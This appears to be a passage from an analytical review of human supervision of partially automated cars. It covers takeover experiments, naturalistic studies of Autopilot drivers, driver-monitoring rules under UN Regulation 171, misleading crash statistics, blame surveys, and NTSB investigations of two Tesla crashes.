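Drivers who reacted later felt more in control, a statistically significant link in the opposite direction from the one expected. Shared control tended to strengthen drivers' feeling of control without slowing their reactions, which counts against complacency as an explanation. The researchers suggest that reacting late requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. Whatever the explanation, drivers' reports of feeling in control are a poor measure of their actual control.

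George and colleagues also expected drivers who intervened more often to feel more responsible. They found no evidence of this (p = 0.90), nor any link between felt responsibility and how far the driver departed from the software's path. With 24 participants, they could have missed a modest effect. Ratings of responsibility were also fairly high in both modes, and this reduced variation makes any relationship harder to detect.

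The high ratings suggest that most participants accepted what the researchers had told them, that they remained fully responsible, even though the system may have limited what they could do. This satisfies part of the tracing condition, since the drivers knew that others could blame them. It does not show that they could have prevented every crash, and making drivers feel responsible appears to be much easier than making them able to intervene.

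In written comments, several drivers disliked the abrupt handovers in traded mode, and in both modes drivers felt less in control when the steering forces opposed what they intended. One driver felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force a manoeuvre, and another when traded control left them with nothing to do. Designers who want drivers to stay engaged therefore have to avoid both forcing manoeuvres on them and leaving them with nothing to do. A single steering stiffness may not suit everyone.

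### Why rare failures are hard to stage

In these experiments each driver met eight failures in about 14 minutes of automated driving. The car in the earlier hypothetical example made 10 dangerous errors per million kilometres. If 100 people each drove that car for half an hour at 80 km/h, they would cover 4,000 kilometres in total, and the expected number of errors would be 0.04. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment 25 times to expect a single error. They therefore have to stage failures to observe any, which means that failures are no longer rare for the drivers in the experiment.

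Repetition makes this worse, because drivers in the meta-analysis took over about a second faster the second time than the first. Of its 129 experiments, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, so many published averages include drivers who had just practised. Victor and colleagues avoided much of this problem by waiting half an hour before introducing the conflict, but that is still short compared with months of uneventful commuting.

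Participants also know that someone is watching them, and those who expect a test may supervise more carefully than they would on the way home from work. But nobody can die in a simulator, so they may take more risks there or respond less urgently. Researchers cannot easily correct for these opposing effects. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments, only five of which used a real car. They argue that simulators can show which conditions make drivers slower even if the measured times are inaccurate.

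This makes some results more useful than others for the argument about control gaps. A test-track experiment can show that some drivers fail even when they have had reminders and are looking at the obstacle, but not how often owners would fail after a year with the car. By then, they might have learned its limits from small mistakes or stopped expecting mistakes at all. George and colleagues' 14 minutes of driving could not show whether the advantage of shared control lasts once people are used to it, and Abbink's claim that shared control preserves skill has not been tested over years of use.

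## Observing drivers on public roads

In naturalistic driving studies, researchers try to find out how people supervise a car they drive every day, which half an hour on a test track cannot show. They fit recording equipment to ordinary cars, either the drivers' own or on loan, and let people use them for weeks or months. The researchers don't stage failures, and the drivers decide when to switch the automation on.

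### What the equipment records

Typically, one camera faces the driver, another covers the hands and lap, and a third films the road ahead. A logger on the car's internal data network records speed, braking, steering and whether the automation is active. Researchers then pick out short stretches of video, such as the seconds around each moment the driver switches the automation off. In each frame, they label where the driver is looking (road, mirrors, instruments, centre screen, lap), how many hands are on the wheel, and any secondary task, such as eating or using a phone.

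This work is slow, which is one reason the samples are small. Eye trackers can do part of it automatically, but for a long time they were too obtrusive or unreliable for everyday driving. In *A reference model for driver attention in automation*, Morando, Victor and Dozza analysed glances from a tracker that proved robust on real roads.

### Where Autopilot drivers look

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have recorded drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, modelled drivers' glances around the time they switched Autopilot off, using 290 non-emergency cases on motorways. The model gives each driver a separate baseline, so that the habits of a few drivers who always look around a lot are not mistaken for an effect of the automation.

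Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than after they had taken over. The most frequent and longest of these glances were down or to the centre console and unrelated to driving, and 22% of them lasted more than two seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 61 metres in two seconds. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between these glances.

The comparison has a weakness, because people switch Autopilot off for a reason. Someone about to leave the motorway would look at the road more even if Autopilot had not been steering. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a companion paper on 16 Tesla owners, also examined drivers switching Autopilot on and the steady driving in between, all in free-flowing motorway traffic. Immediately after they switched it on, glances down and to the centre console rose by more than 18%, and the proportion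 of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Some of those glances may have been checks that Autopilot was working, but that would not explain the increase in hands-free driving.

Bainbridge expected attention to lapse after about half an hour of uneventful watching, but these drivers relaxed at once. This looks more like a decision that the car could manage than like fatigue, so rest breaks or shorter stints would do little to prevent it.

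### A month with the same car

A 2020 study by MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, followed 20 volunteers who were new to the technology. For a month, some drove with adaptive cruise control alone and others with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that the chance of a driver showing signs of disengagement more than doubled over the month with Pilot Assist. Once drivers were used to it, they were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Manual drivers seldom do this, so it may still have been uncommon with Pilot Assist. Cruise control alone had a weaker effect.

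Two further studies appeared in 2024. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes 29 drivers, in three groups, who used different versions of Pilot Assist for four weeks. Depending on the group, inattention either grew over the month or was there almost from the start. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, in both the first and second fortnights. The researchers could not tell whether the software version explained the differences between groups, and with about ten drivers in each, a few unusually distractible people could have produced them. But all three groups were more distracted with the system than without it.

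The other study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They drove about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. If a driver ignored the first reminder, the car gave more insistent warnings, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Quartz reports that initial reminders rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64% between the first and fourth weeks. If both figures are rates over the same driving, the chance that a reminder would escalate fell by about 71% (0.36/1.26 ≈ 0.29).

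Drivers answered reminders sooner, but they also needed more of them and took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a warning had stopped. They seem to have learned what response the car required and how long they had to give it, and to have done about that much. A manufacturer could present the second figure as a success because responses were faster, but the reminders trained drivers to respond to reminders, which is a different skill from watching the road.

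These cars ran software from several years ago, and manufacturers have since changed how they monitor drivers, so the results are better evidence of how people adapt to monitoring than of how any car on sale in 2026 performs.

### Sensing hands and eyes

The simplest monitor uses a sensor already built into the power steering. When the driver turns the wheel or resists its movement, a thin bar in the steering column twists slightly, and the sensor measures the torque. If the torque stays near zero for too long, the software registers the driver's hands as off the wheel.

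A relaxed hand on the wheel produces almost no torque. In the Tesla study, about half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. It is more dangerous when the system treats a distracted driver as attentive, which can happen because a driver can apply some torque while looking at a phone. Some manufacturers instead use a touch-sensitive rim, which detects a resting hand but also cannot detect where the driver is looking.

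Camera-based systems monitor the driver's face, using infrared light that is invisible to the driver so that they can work at night. The software locates the eyes and other features, estimates the direction of the head and gaze, and assigns the gaze to an area such as the windscreen, a mirror or the lap. It also times how long the gaze stays off the road. Strong sunlight, dark glasses or a hand in front of the face can interrupt the measurement, and the software may then have to rely on head position instead.

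In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, some drivers crashed into objects they were looking at, so even a perfect measurement of gaze would not have flagged them. The camera is still a large improvement on measuring steering torque alone, since a driver who isn't looking at the road will miss most hazards.

### The safeguard ratings

In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial driving automation. Of 14 systems, it rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). For a good rating, a car must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give visual and audible warnings, and slow to a stop if the driver does not respond. The driver must start or confirm every lane change, and the steering assistance must not discourage the driver from steering too. The automation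 must not work above 80 mph, or when automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention is switched off.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
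| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

A system's overall grade does not reliably show how well it monitors the driver. On monitoring alone, two of the 14 systems were rated acceptable, four marginal and eight poor. Ford's two systems had the best monitoring but were rated poor overall, and both scored poorly on the requirement to keep the other safety features on. Super Cruise had poor monitoring but a better overall grade than either Ford system.

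IIHS's ratings page lists the same 14 systems, in cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years, so it is little help to someone choosing a hands-free car in 2026. The ratings also assess equipment, and IIHS has not shown that drivers of better-rated cars crash less. A system could earn a good rating and still leave a control gap if attentive drivers cannot correct its errors in time.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

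Outside the United States, many countries approve cars under United Nations regulations. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets the rules for Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. Cars approved under it must monitor both hands and gaze. Above 10 km/h, the original text requires this sequence for a driver who keeps looking away:

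1. After at most 5 seconds, the car asks for eyes on the road.
2. At most 3 seconds later, it repeats the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration.
3. Within another 5 seconds, it tells the driver to take over the steering at once.
4. No later than 10 seconds after the first forceful warning, it begins to bring itself to a safe stop.

A driver can look away for up to 18 seconds before the car begins to stop. A separate sequence applies when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The car must prompt the driver to put them back after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

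An amended version, which the United Nations (2025) declared binding from 26 September 2025, lets a car drop the request for hands on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) tightens the limit on looking away in exchange. It stays at 5 seconds up to 60 km/h and falls in a straight line to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. Between those speeds the limit t, in seconds, at v km/h is:

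t = 5 − 1.5 × (v − 60)/70

| Speed | Longest look away before a warning | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 5.0 s | 83 m |
| 100 km/h | 4.1 s | 115 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m |

The time limit for looking away from the road gets shorter as the car goes faster, but the car still travels farther in that time. Before the original rules were adopted, Mütze (2024) argued in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that the limit should be shorter.

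The amended rules also address some of the habits found in the road studies. If a driver looks up after a warning but within two seconds looks away again for at least a second, the system must immediately warn them again. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. Repeated forceful warnings, or a single automatic stop, lock the system for at least 30 minutes. In hands-free driving, the car must also react if the driver's gaze has not moved for a significant time, which is a rough test for staring ahead without paying attention. According to the original text, driver monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

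The warning times are of little use for the car on the worn bend, because it leaves its lane in about one second and a driver may look away for almost five without hearing a warning. Other paragraphs apply more directly. A system meant to steer on roads without lane markings must use other information to find its path. The manufacturer must document any limit of the system that the car cannot detect, and justify to the approval authority why this does not make it unsafe. Failures must remain controllable, given the driver's likely reaction time. This comes close to the duty that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assign to enablers, though the paragraph on controllability does not specify what share of drivers must succeed.

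The rules are still loosening. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that further amendments were adopted. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises them as covering manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, both away from motorways and during hands-free driving, along with stricter monitoring. Countries had six months to object to the previous amendments, so on the same timetable the new ones would take effect around the end of 2026 at the earliest. A car that starts its own lane changes could not earn a good rating from IIHS, whose standard leaves the decision to change lanes to the driver.

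At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). That explains why the amendments came so quickly but doesn't answer the question. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that a camera cannot detect whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) adds that the European Union has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems.

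### Insurance and crash records

IIHS (2024) found little sign that cars with partial automation produce fewer insurance claims and police reports than similar cars without it, as they should if the technology prevented many crashes. The clearest evidence came from BMW and Nissan models that had been on the road for several years. The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, studied them in 2021, and a new IIHS analysis of the same vehicles confirmed that partial automation added no safety benefit. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compared it to power windows and heated seats.

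The word "added" matters because cars with lane centring usually also have automatic emergency braking, and a study that ignored this would credit lane centring with preventing crashes that the emergency braking prevented.

A null result of this kind is weaker than it sounds, because records of which equipment a car has do not usually show whether the driver was using it. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers use lane centring mainly on motorways and that only 10% of their crashes would happen in the situations where they use it. Halving those crashes would cut the total by 5%, and doubling them would raise it by 10%. Changes of that size are easy to miss among differences between drivers, so the data are stronger evidence against a large overall benefit than against a modest benefit or harm while the feature is on. The data also concern older systems, and no comparable result settles the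 matter for the hands-free cars of 2026.

### Why crashes per mile mislead

Manufacturers know when the automation is on, and some publish crash rates for the miles driven with it. In its safety report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla gave one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. These figures appear to show that Autopilot cut the risk of a crash by a factor of more than six.

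Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads because they have no junctions, cyclists or oncoming traffic. In an invented example where the automation makes no difference, drivers have 0.2 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1.2 on other roads, with or without Autopilot.

| | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
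|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 95% | 0.25 | 4.0 million |
| Automation off | 25% | 0.95 | 1.05 million |

The automation appears almost four times as safe only because of where people switch it on. The same can happen on a single road if drivers take over in heavy rain or at roadworks, because the automation then drives the easier miles.

Comparing a manufacturer's customers with the national average adds further problems, because the difference in crash rates partly reflects the ages of the drivers and their cars. Teenagers crash far more often than middle-aged drivers, and few of them own expensive new cars. New cars also have better brakes, tyres and emergency systems than the average car, whoever is steering.

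Crash figures also depend on how a crash is defined. Tesla counts only those in which an airbag or other active restraint deploys, whereas police records include many milder collisions. Regulation 171 originally defined a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that happened with the system switched on and either caused an injury needing medical help or triggered an airbag or similar protection. Under that wording, a crash would have counted as manual if the driver switched the system off two seconds before impact. The amended regulation also requires manufacturers to report crashes in which the system was on during the previous five seconds. Tesla uses a five-second window too, so switching the system off just before impact does not explain its figures.

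Adjusting for differences in roads, drivers and cars would help, but it needs detailed mileage data that manufacturers rarely publish. Manufacturers could run a better test because they control features through software. They could make lane centring available to a random half of willing customers for a year and compare all crashes in the two groups. Including crashes that happened with the feature off would also capture any loss of skill that carried over into manual driving.

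### The errors that drivers catch

None of these figures gives the operator's catch rate, which is essential to the argument about control gaps. Crash records show, at best, only the errors that nobody corrected. An error-prone car with a vigilant driver could leave as many errors uncorrected as a better car with an inattentive driver, and the two would look the same in those records.

Road video could in principle separate the two cases, because it shows interventions that insurers don't hear about, but dangerous errors are rare. The 14 Tesla drivers covered about 19,000 kilometres on Autopilot. At the rate in the earlier invented example, 10 dangerous errors per million kilometres, the whole study would be expected to capture 0.2 errors. Researchers would need about 10 million kilometres of recordings to observe even 100.

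Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a driver catching the car's error. A driver who brakes behind a slowing lorry may have prevented a collision, or may have braked a second before the car would have. Morando and colleagues excluded emergencies from the 290 disengagements they examined, so most of these may not have corrected any error. On an empty road, an error may have no consequences and the driver may not notice it, so it is never recorded as one the driver missed.

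Future studies could combine the two kinds of research. The glance model supplies realistic sequences of glances at and away from the road, and a simulation can insert a braking car or a missing lane line at any point in them. Researchers could then estimate how often a driver would have been looking in time, without waiting for the failure to happen or warning anyone that it might. The simulation would still need experimental data to estimate whether the driver would have understood what they saw.

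## Interviews and surveys about control and blame

Researchers have to ask drivers what they think the automation can do and whether they feel responsible for it, because cameras in a car can record where drivers look but not what they think or feel. A group at Delft University of Technology analysed interviews with 103 people who used Tesla's driving systems, and other researchers have asked the public whom they blame when a driver and a car both fail.

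### What the Tesla users said about the car

The interviewees used Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a Level 2 system then in limited release that also drove in cities. The researchers found them mostly through Tesla groups on social media. The Zoom interviews lasted 78 minutes on average and covered when people felt unsafe, where they kept their hands and whether they stayed alert. Nobody mentioned meaningful human control to the interviewees. The Delft group applied that theory afterwards to 99 of the interviews, leaving out four in German.

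In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) examined only tracking, and considered only the driver's own reasons. They used software to search the transcripts for passages where a word for a driving task, such as "brake", appeared near a word such as "safe" or "trust". They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

In all 37 descriptions of feeling unsafe, the car had not done what the driver wanted. But this was also true of 13 of the 54 descriptions of feeling safe (24%). Some of these drivers felt safe because they could easily take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Others assumed that the car's decision was better than their own.

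These codes assess only the car, but tracking is a condition on the whole system, including the driver. A driver who promptly overrides needless braking may be part of a system that tracks the right reasons. If so, the driver has some justification for feeling safe. Drivers who attribute a disagreement with the car to its superior skill are more worrying, because they may do the same when the car is wrong.

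*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller study that used the same interviews to examine both tracking and tracing. For tracking, it covered four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance. It counted a feature as meeting the manufacturer's expectations if the feature behaved as Tesla's website described, and as meeting the driver's expectations if the driver felt safe or trusted it.

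Blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance met both sets of expectations in more than 80% of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings did so less consistently. Drivers said these features had saved them from cars they had not seen, but also complained of "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for no reason. One driver had to take over because the car, travelling at motorway speed, was about to hit a piece of wood and gave no alert. Some features alarmed people even when they worked as described, such as when a car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles.

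In this analysis, no driver felt safe about a feature that had failed to work as described. The researchers asked here whether a feature matched Tesla's description, whereas for the conference paper they had asked whether the car did what the driver wanted. That difference, rather than any change in the drivers' views, explains why the two results seem to contradict each other.

The percentages count mentions in conversation and do not measure reliability, and some of the coding behind them is debatable. Several passages coded as lane departure avoidance praise how Autopilot steers continuously on long trips, which is lane centring. In another passage, the car stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane and drove straight on. Suryana and colleagues coded this as a failure but also wrote that the feature was working as intended. They recommend that future studies have a second person check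 the coding.

### Knowing the rules and following them

For tracing, Suryana and colleagues chose the driver as the person who must understand the system and accept responsibility, because Tesla assigns drivers that role. They took their criteria from Tesla's instructions and grouped the answers into themes.

| Criterion | Theme | Drivers who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
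| | One hand | 13 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 16 |
| Staying alert | Watching the surroundings | 17 |
| | Attention on motorways | 7 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 26 |
| Ready to correct the car | Hands and steering wheel | 19 |
| | Feet and pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 28 |
| Responsibility | Accepts control and responsibility | 19 |

Drivers generally knew the rules but followed them selectively. Some rested a hand on the wheel with just enough weight to satisfy the torque sensor, or jiggled the wheel when a prompt appeared. Many relaxed with Autopilot on the motorway and watched FSD Beta much more closely. One described being "hyper aware" with FSD Beta, and another felt less prepared with Autopilot because it had made fewer mistakes. This fits the concern that operators catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, although motorways also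 demand less attention than city streets.

The only theme about responsibility was that drivers accepted it. One driver expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. But the researchers kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so up to four could have rejected responsibility without that view appearing in the results. Drivers also had to agree to remain responsible before they could use Autopilot, and some may just have been repeating Tesla's terms.

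Suryana and colleagues' tracing codes are less informative about understanding, because the codes for "knowledge" mainly record whether drivers knew and followed Tesla's rules. Someone can know that both hands belong on the wheel without knowing that the car may miss a piece of wood on the road. Suryana and colleagues do report that other answers showed a general grasp of the systems' limits and of the need to supervise them.

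The researchers conclude that Autopilot and FSD Beta "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control. The interviews are not enough to support this conclusion for the tracing condition, which requires only one suitable person. That person could be an engineer at Tesla, and the researchers interviewed only users. The interviews do show that the people Tesla relies on to supervise the car often admit to supervising it less than Tesla requires.

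### What drivers can report about themselves

Drivers' admissions that they no longer pay full attention deserve more weight than their assurances that they are always alert. They have little to gain by admitting inattention to a researcher, whereas claiming to be alert fits what Tesla instructs them to do. Interviews are also a good way to learn what people believe about a system and why they trust it.

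Interviews and surveys cannot measure how often drivers catch the car's errors, because drivers cannot report errors they did not notice. Drivers also cannot know how quickly they would react in an emergency they have never had. The drivers who found it easy to take over were describing occasions when they saw the problem in time. In the simulator experiment with the motorcycle, drivers who reacted later felt more in control.

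The sample was also unusual. Members of online Tesla groups may know more about the systems than most owners, or be more enthusiastic about them, and Tesla had chosen FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores. The interviews date from 2023 or earlier, so they describe older software.

### Blame when both drivers fail

Awad et al. (2020) asked people in the United States to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who had to monitor the first and correct mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and a machine monitored by a human resembles Autopilot. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100. In the first three studies, they also rated how much each driver had caused the death.

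In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into the pedestrian. Participants then mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. In others the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing, so both made a mistake. Here participants blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants in the comparison | Format | Extra points for the human |
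|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing five people and one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Mock news article | 2.6 |

The direction of the gap in blame is consistent across the studies, but its size varies. In the representative sample the machine scored about 66, so a gap of 2.6 points means people blamed the two almost equally. Awad and Levine worry that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers and suggest that federal rules should set the safety standards instead. The large gaps in the first two studies support that worry much better than the small gap in the last one.

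A comparison in the second study may matter more to manufacturers. Participants gave a fully automated car 75.6 points when it failed to avoid the pedestrian, but only 59.5 to a car that made the same mistake while a human was monitoring it. The representative survey did not include a fully automated car, so it is unclear whether a human monitor would lower the car's score as much among the wider public.

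In these stories the human driver keeps the car on course instead of swerving, and nothing suggests that the driver lacked time to swerve. Participants may therefore have been right to blame the driver. To find out whether people put less blame on a driver who can do little, researchers have to vary what the driver can do.

### Blame when the driver is less able to act

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave crash stories to 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. In each story, a car drives itself successfully for a long time, then encounters an unfamiliar situation and asks the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails, and the car crashes. Depending on the story, Robyn had been watching the road, looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner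 or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants recognised that Robyn was less aware of the situation and less able to take control when distracted. They still rated Robyn's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale. They were no more lenient when Robyn's mind wandered than when Robyn chose to do something distracting.

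Perceived ability made almost no difference to how much responsibility participants assigned to Robyn. For each point by which they rated Robyn less able, they assigned 0.07 points less responsibility, so a driver rated 50 points less able would be assigned 3.5 points less. The 99% confidence interval for that 50-point difference runs from 11.5 points less responsibility to 3.5 points more. Even 11.5 points would be a small reduction for such a large difference in ability.

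Participants' comments help to explain this. Many thought that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and should have known what it required. A few held Robyn less responsible, mentioning that people are easily distracted and slow to react. Most participants had rarely or never driven a partially automated car.

Beckers and colleagues call the mismatch a "culpability gap", because they think a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability. That standard is too simple for some of the stories. Like the drunk driver, someone who reads the news for several minutes in a car that needs supervision is to blame because of an earlier choice. The daydreaming driver is a better example of a culpability gap, since people do not usually choose to let their minds wander. The driver who was watching the road all along is another. Participants held this driver somewhat less responsible, but did not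 shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer.

The stories also don't specify how many seconds Robyn had to react. The claim that Robyn could not reasonably avoid the crash comes from other research on takeovers, which participants had not read. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, one of the researchers, said that people hold the driver responsible even when they know this is unreasonable, but the ratings show only that participants knew the driver was less able.

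Driver and manufacturer differed by about 56 points here, while human and machine differed by 2.6 in the representative American survey. Neither number is a general measure of how much the public blames drivers, and the wording may explain much of the gap between them. Awad and Levine described a machine that made a mistake, while the car in Robyn's story detected its limit and requested help. Beckers and colleagues also asked about "responsibility", which can mean legal liability or the duties of a role as well as moral blame.

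### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. This can happen by accident or by design. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, Elish was challenging the assurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the automation.

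She developed the idea from well-known accidents and their media coverage. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the operators at Chernobyl and to the safety driver whom prosecutors charged after an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018. It also warns that companies selling AI systems can use a human in the loop to shift liability to users and contractors.

The surveys partly support this account. Participants blamed a machine less for the same mistake when a human was monitoring it, which is the protective effect Elish describes. Participants in the Delft survey also made little allowance for a driver's reduced ability. Beckers and colleagues add that in earlier surveys people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver had no means of overriding the car. A driver who has a steering wheel may therefore be blamed even when there is no time to use it.

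No experiment in this group combines these elements. A better test would use a case like the worn bend, give the driver either one second or twenty to respond, and include a driverless car for comparison. If the crumple zone idea is right, people would still blame the driver who had one second, and would blame the manufacturer less than if the car had no driver.

News reports could help produce such judgments, but they are hard to interpret. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving made up 28.7% of the contributing factors for cars with low-level automation and 9.8% for other motor vehicles. Automation may have made drivers less attentive, or reporters may have been more likely to mention distraction when a car had automation. The drivers may also have been different,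 since speeding was also more common among drivers of cars with automation (24.0% against 13.1%).

An operator's own sense of responsibility can change as well. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people felt when they oversaw an AI system and a decision aid limited them to six, four, two or one possible interventions. They were especially interested in cases where the aid was wrong. They recommend that designers give overseers the knowledge and influence that moral responsibility requires, and keep overseers from treating the AI as a moral agent. The study did not involve cars, but a driver who can only brake too late is in a similar position to an overseer with one option.

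### Why blame does not settle who deserves it

A survey can show that people blame a driver, but not that the driver deserves it. Participants might blame the driver because they overestimate how quickly an attentive person can take over, which would be a factual mistake. Or they might know the facts and think that anyone who chooses to use a Level 2 system must answer for what it does. Survey results can neither prove nor refute that moral position, which is close to the one Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke defend.

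Researchers could separate these explanations by telling half the participants how drivers perform in takeover experiments. If those participants blamed the driver less, ignorance would explain part of the original judgment. Beckers and colleagues did not give participants this information and leave open whether it would change their judgments. The answer matters in court because jurors bring their own assumptions about drivers, and expert witnesses can correct a mistaken belief about reaction times more easily than a moral conviction.

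## Investigations of car crashes

Crash investigators can establish what a car and its driver did in the last seconds before a real collision. Drivers often cannot report this themselves, and researchers cannot stage real collisions in experiments. In the United States, two agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of selected accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them. It does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars and can make manufacturers recall them.

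### Two lorries across the road

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling along a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof, and the driver died. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 went under a lorry crossing a similar road in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver was killed. The figures below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) for the first crash and its *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* for the second.

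| | Williston | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed (speed limit) | 74 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) |
| Automatic steering switched on | About 6 minutes before impact | 9.9 seconds before impact |
| Driver's last recorded action | Raised the set speed 1 min 51 s before impact | No torque on the wheel for the last 7.7 s |
| Warning or braking by the car | None | None |

Both were silent failures. The Model S had automatic emergency braking, but Tesla had designed it for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and none of the manufacturers NHTSA asked had a 2016 system designed to brake for crossing traffic. In Delray Beach the camera did not track the lorry consistently, and the camera and radar data never agreed on the presence of an obstacle, which the emergency braking required.

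The NTSB calculated that the Williston driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry and respond, counting from when the car came over a crest 345 metres away until the impact. But a witness saw the car come over the crest before the lorry began its turn, so for part of that time the lorry was still waiting in a turning lane. The driver therefore had less time to respond to the turn, though probably still several seconds, since the cab and part of the trailer had crossed before the car arrived.

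At Delray Beach the margin was narrower. A security camera shows another car passing in front of the lorry about four seconds before the crash, and the lorry starting to cross after that. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a, which it would cover in v/2a seconds without braking. For 69 mph and firm braking of 8 m/s², this is 1.9 seconds. To stop in time, the driver therefore had about two seconds to notice the lorry and start braking. The model of takeover times discussed earlier gives an average of about 1.8 seconds for an unwarned driver in an urgent situation. He might not have needed to stop completely, because the rest of the trailer would have cleared his path in roughly another two seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to take evasive action. That seems right for many drivers,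 though they would have had little time to spare.

Neither driver acted to avoid the crash. On the Williston trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime, but each time the driver could keep using Autopilot by touching the wheel. The Delray Beach driver received no warning. At his speed, the car would issue the first warning only after detecting no hands for about 25 seconds, during which it would travel more than 770 metres.

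The Delray Beach figures may not show that the driver let go of the wheel, because a resting hand may not produce enough torque for the sensor to detect. If he did let go, he did so about two seconds after switching on the automated steering, on a road he took to work every day. Like the drivers in the road studies, he cannot have been worn down by long monitoring.

### Whose job it was to choose the road

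Tesla stated in its manual that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, which have slip roads instead of junctions. The highway at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. The software in both cars could determine what kind of road the car was on but still let the driver use Autopilot. At Williston it would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph.

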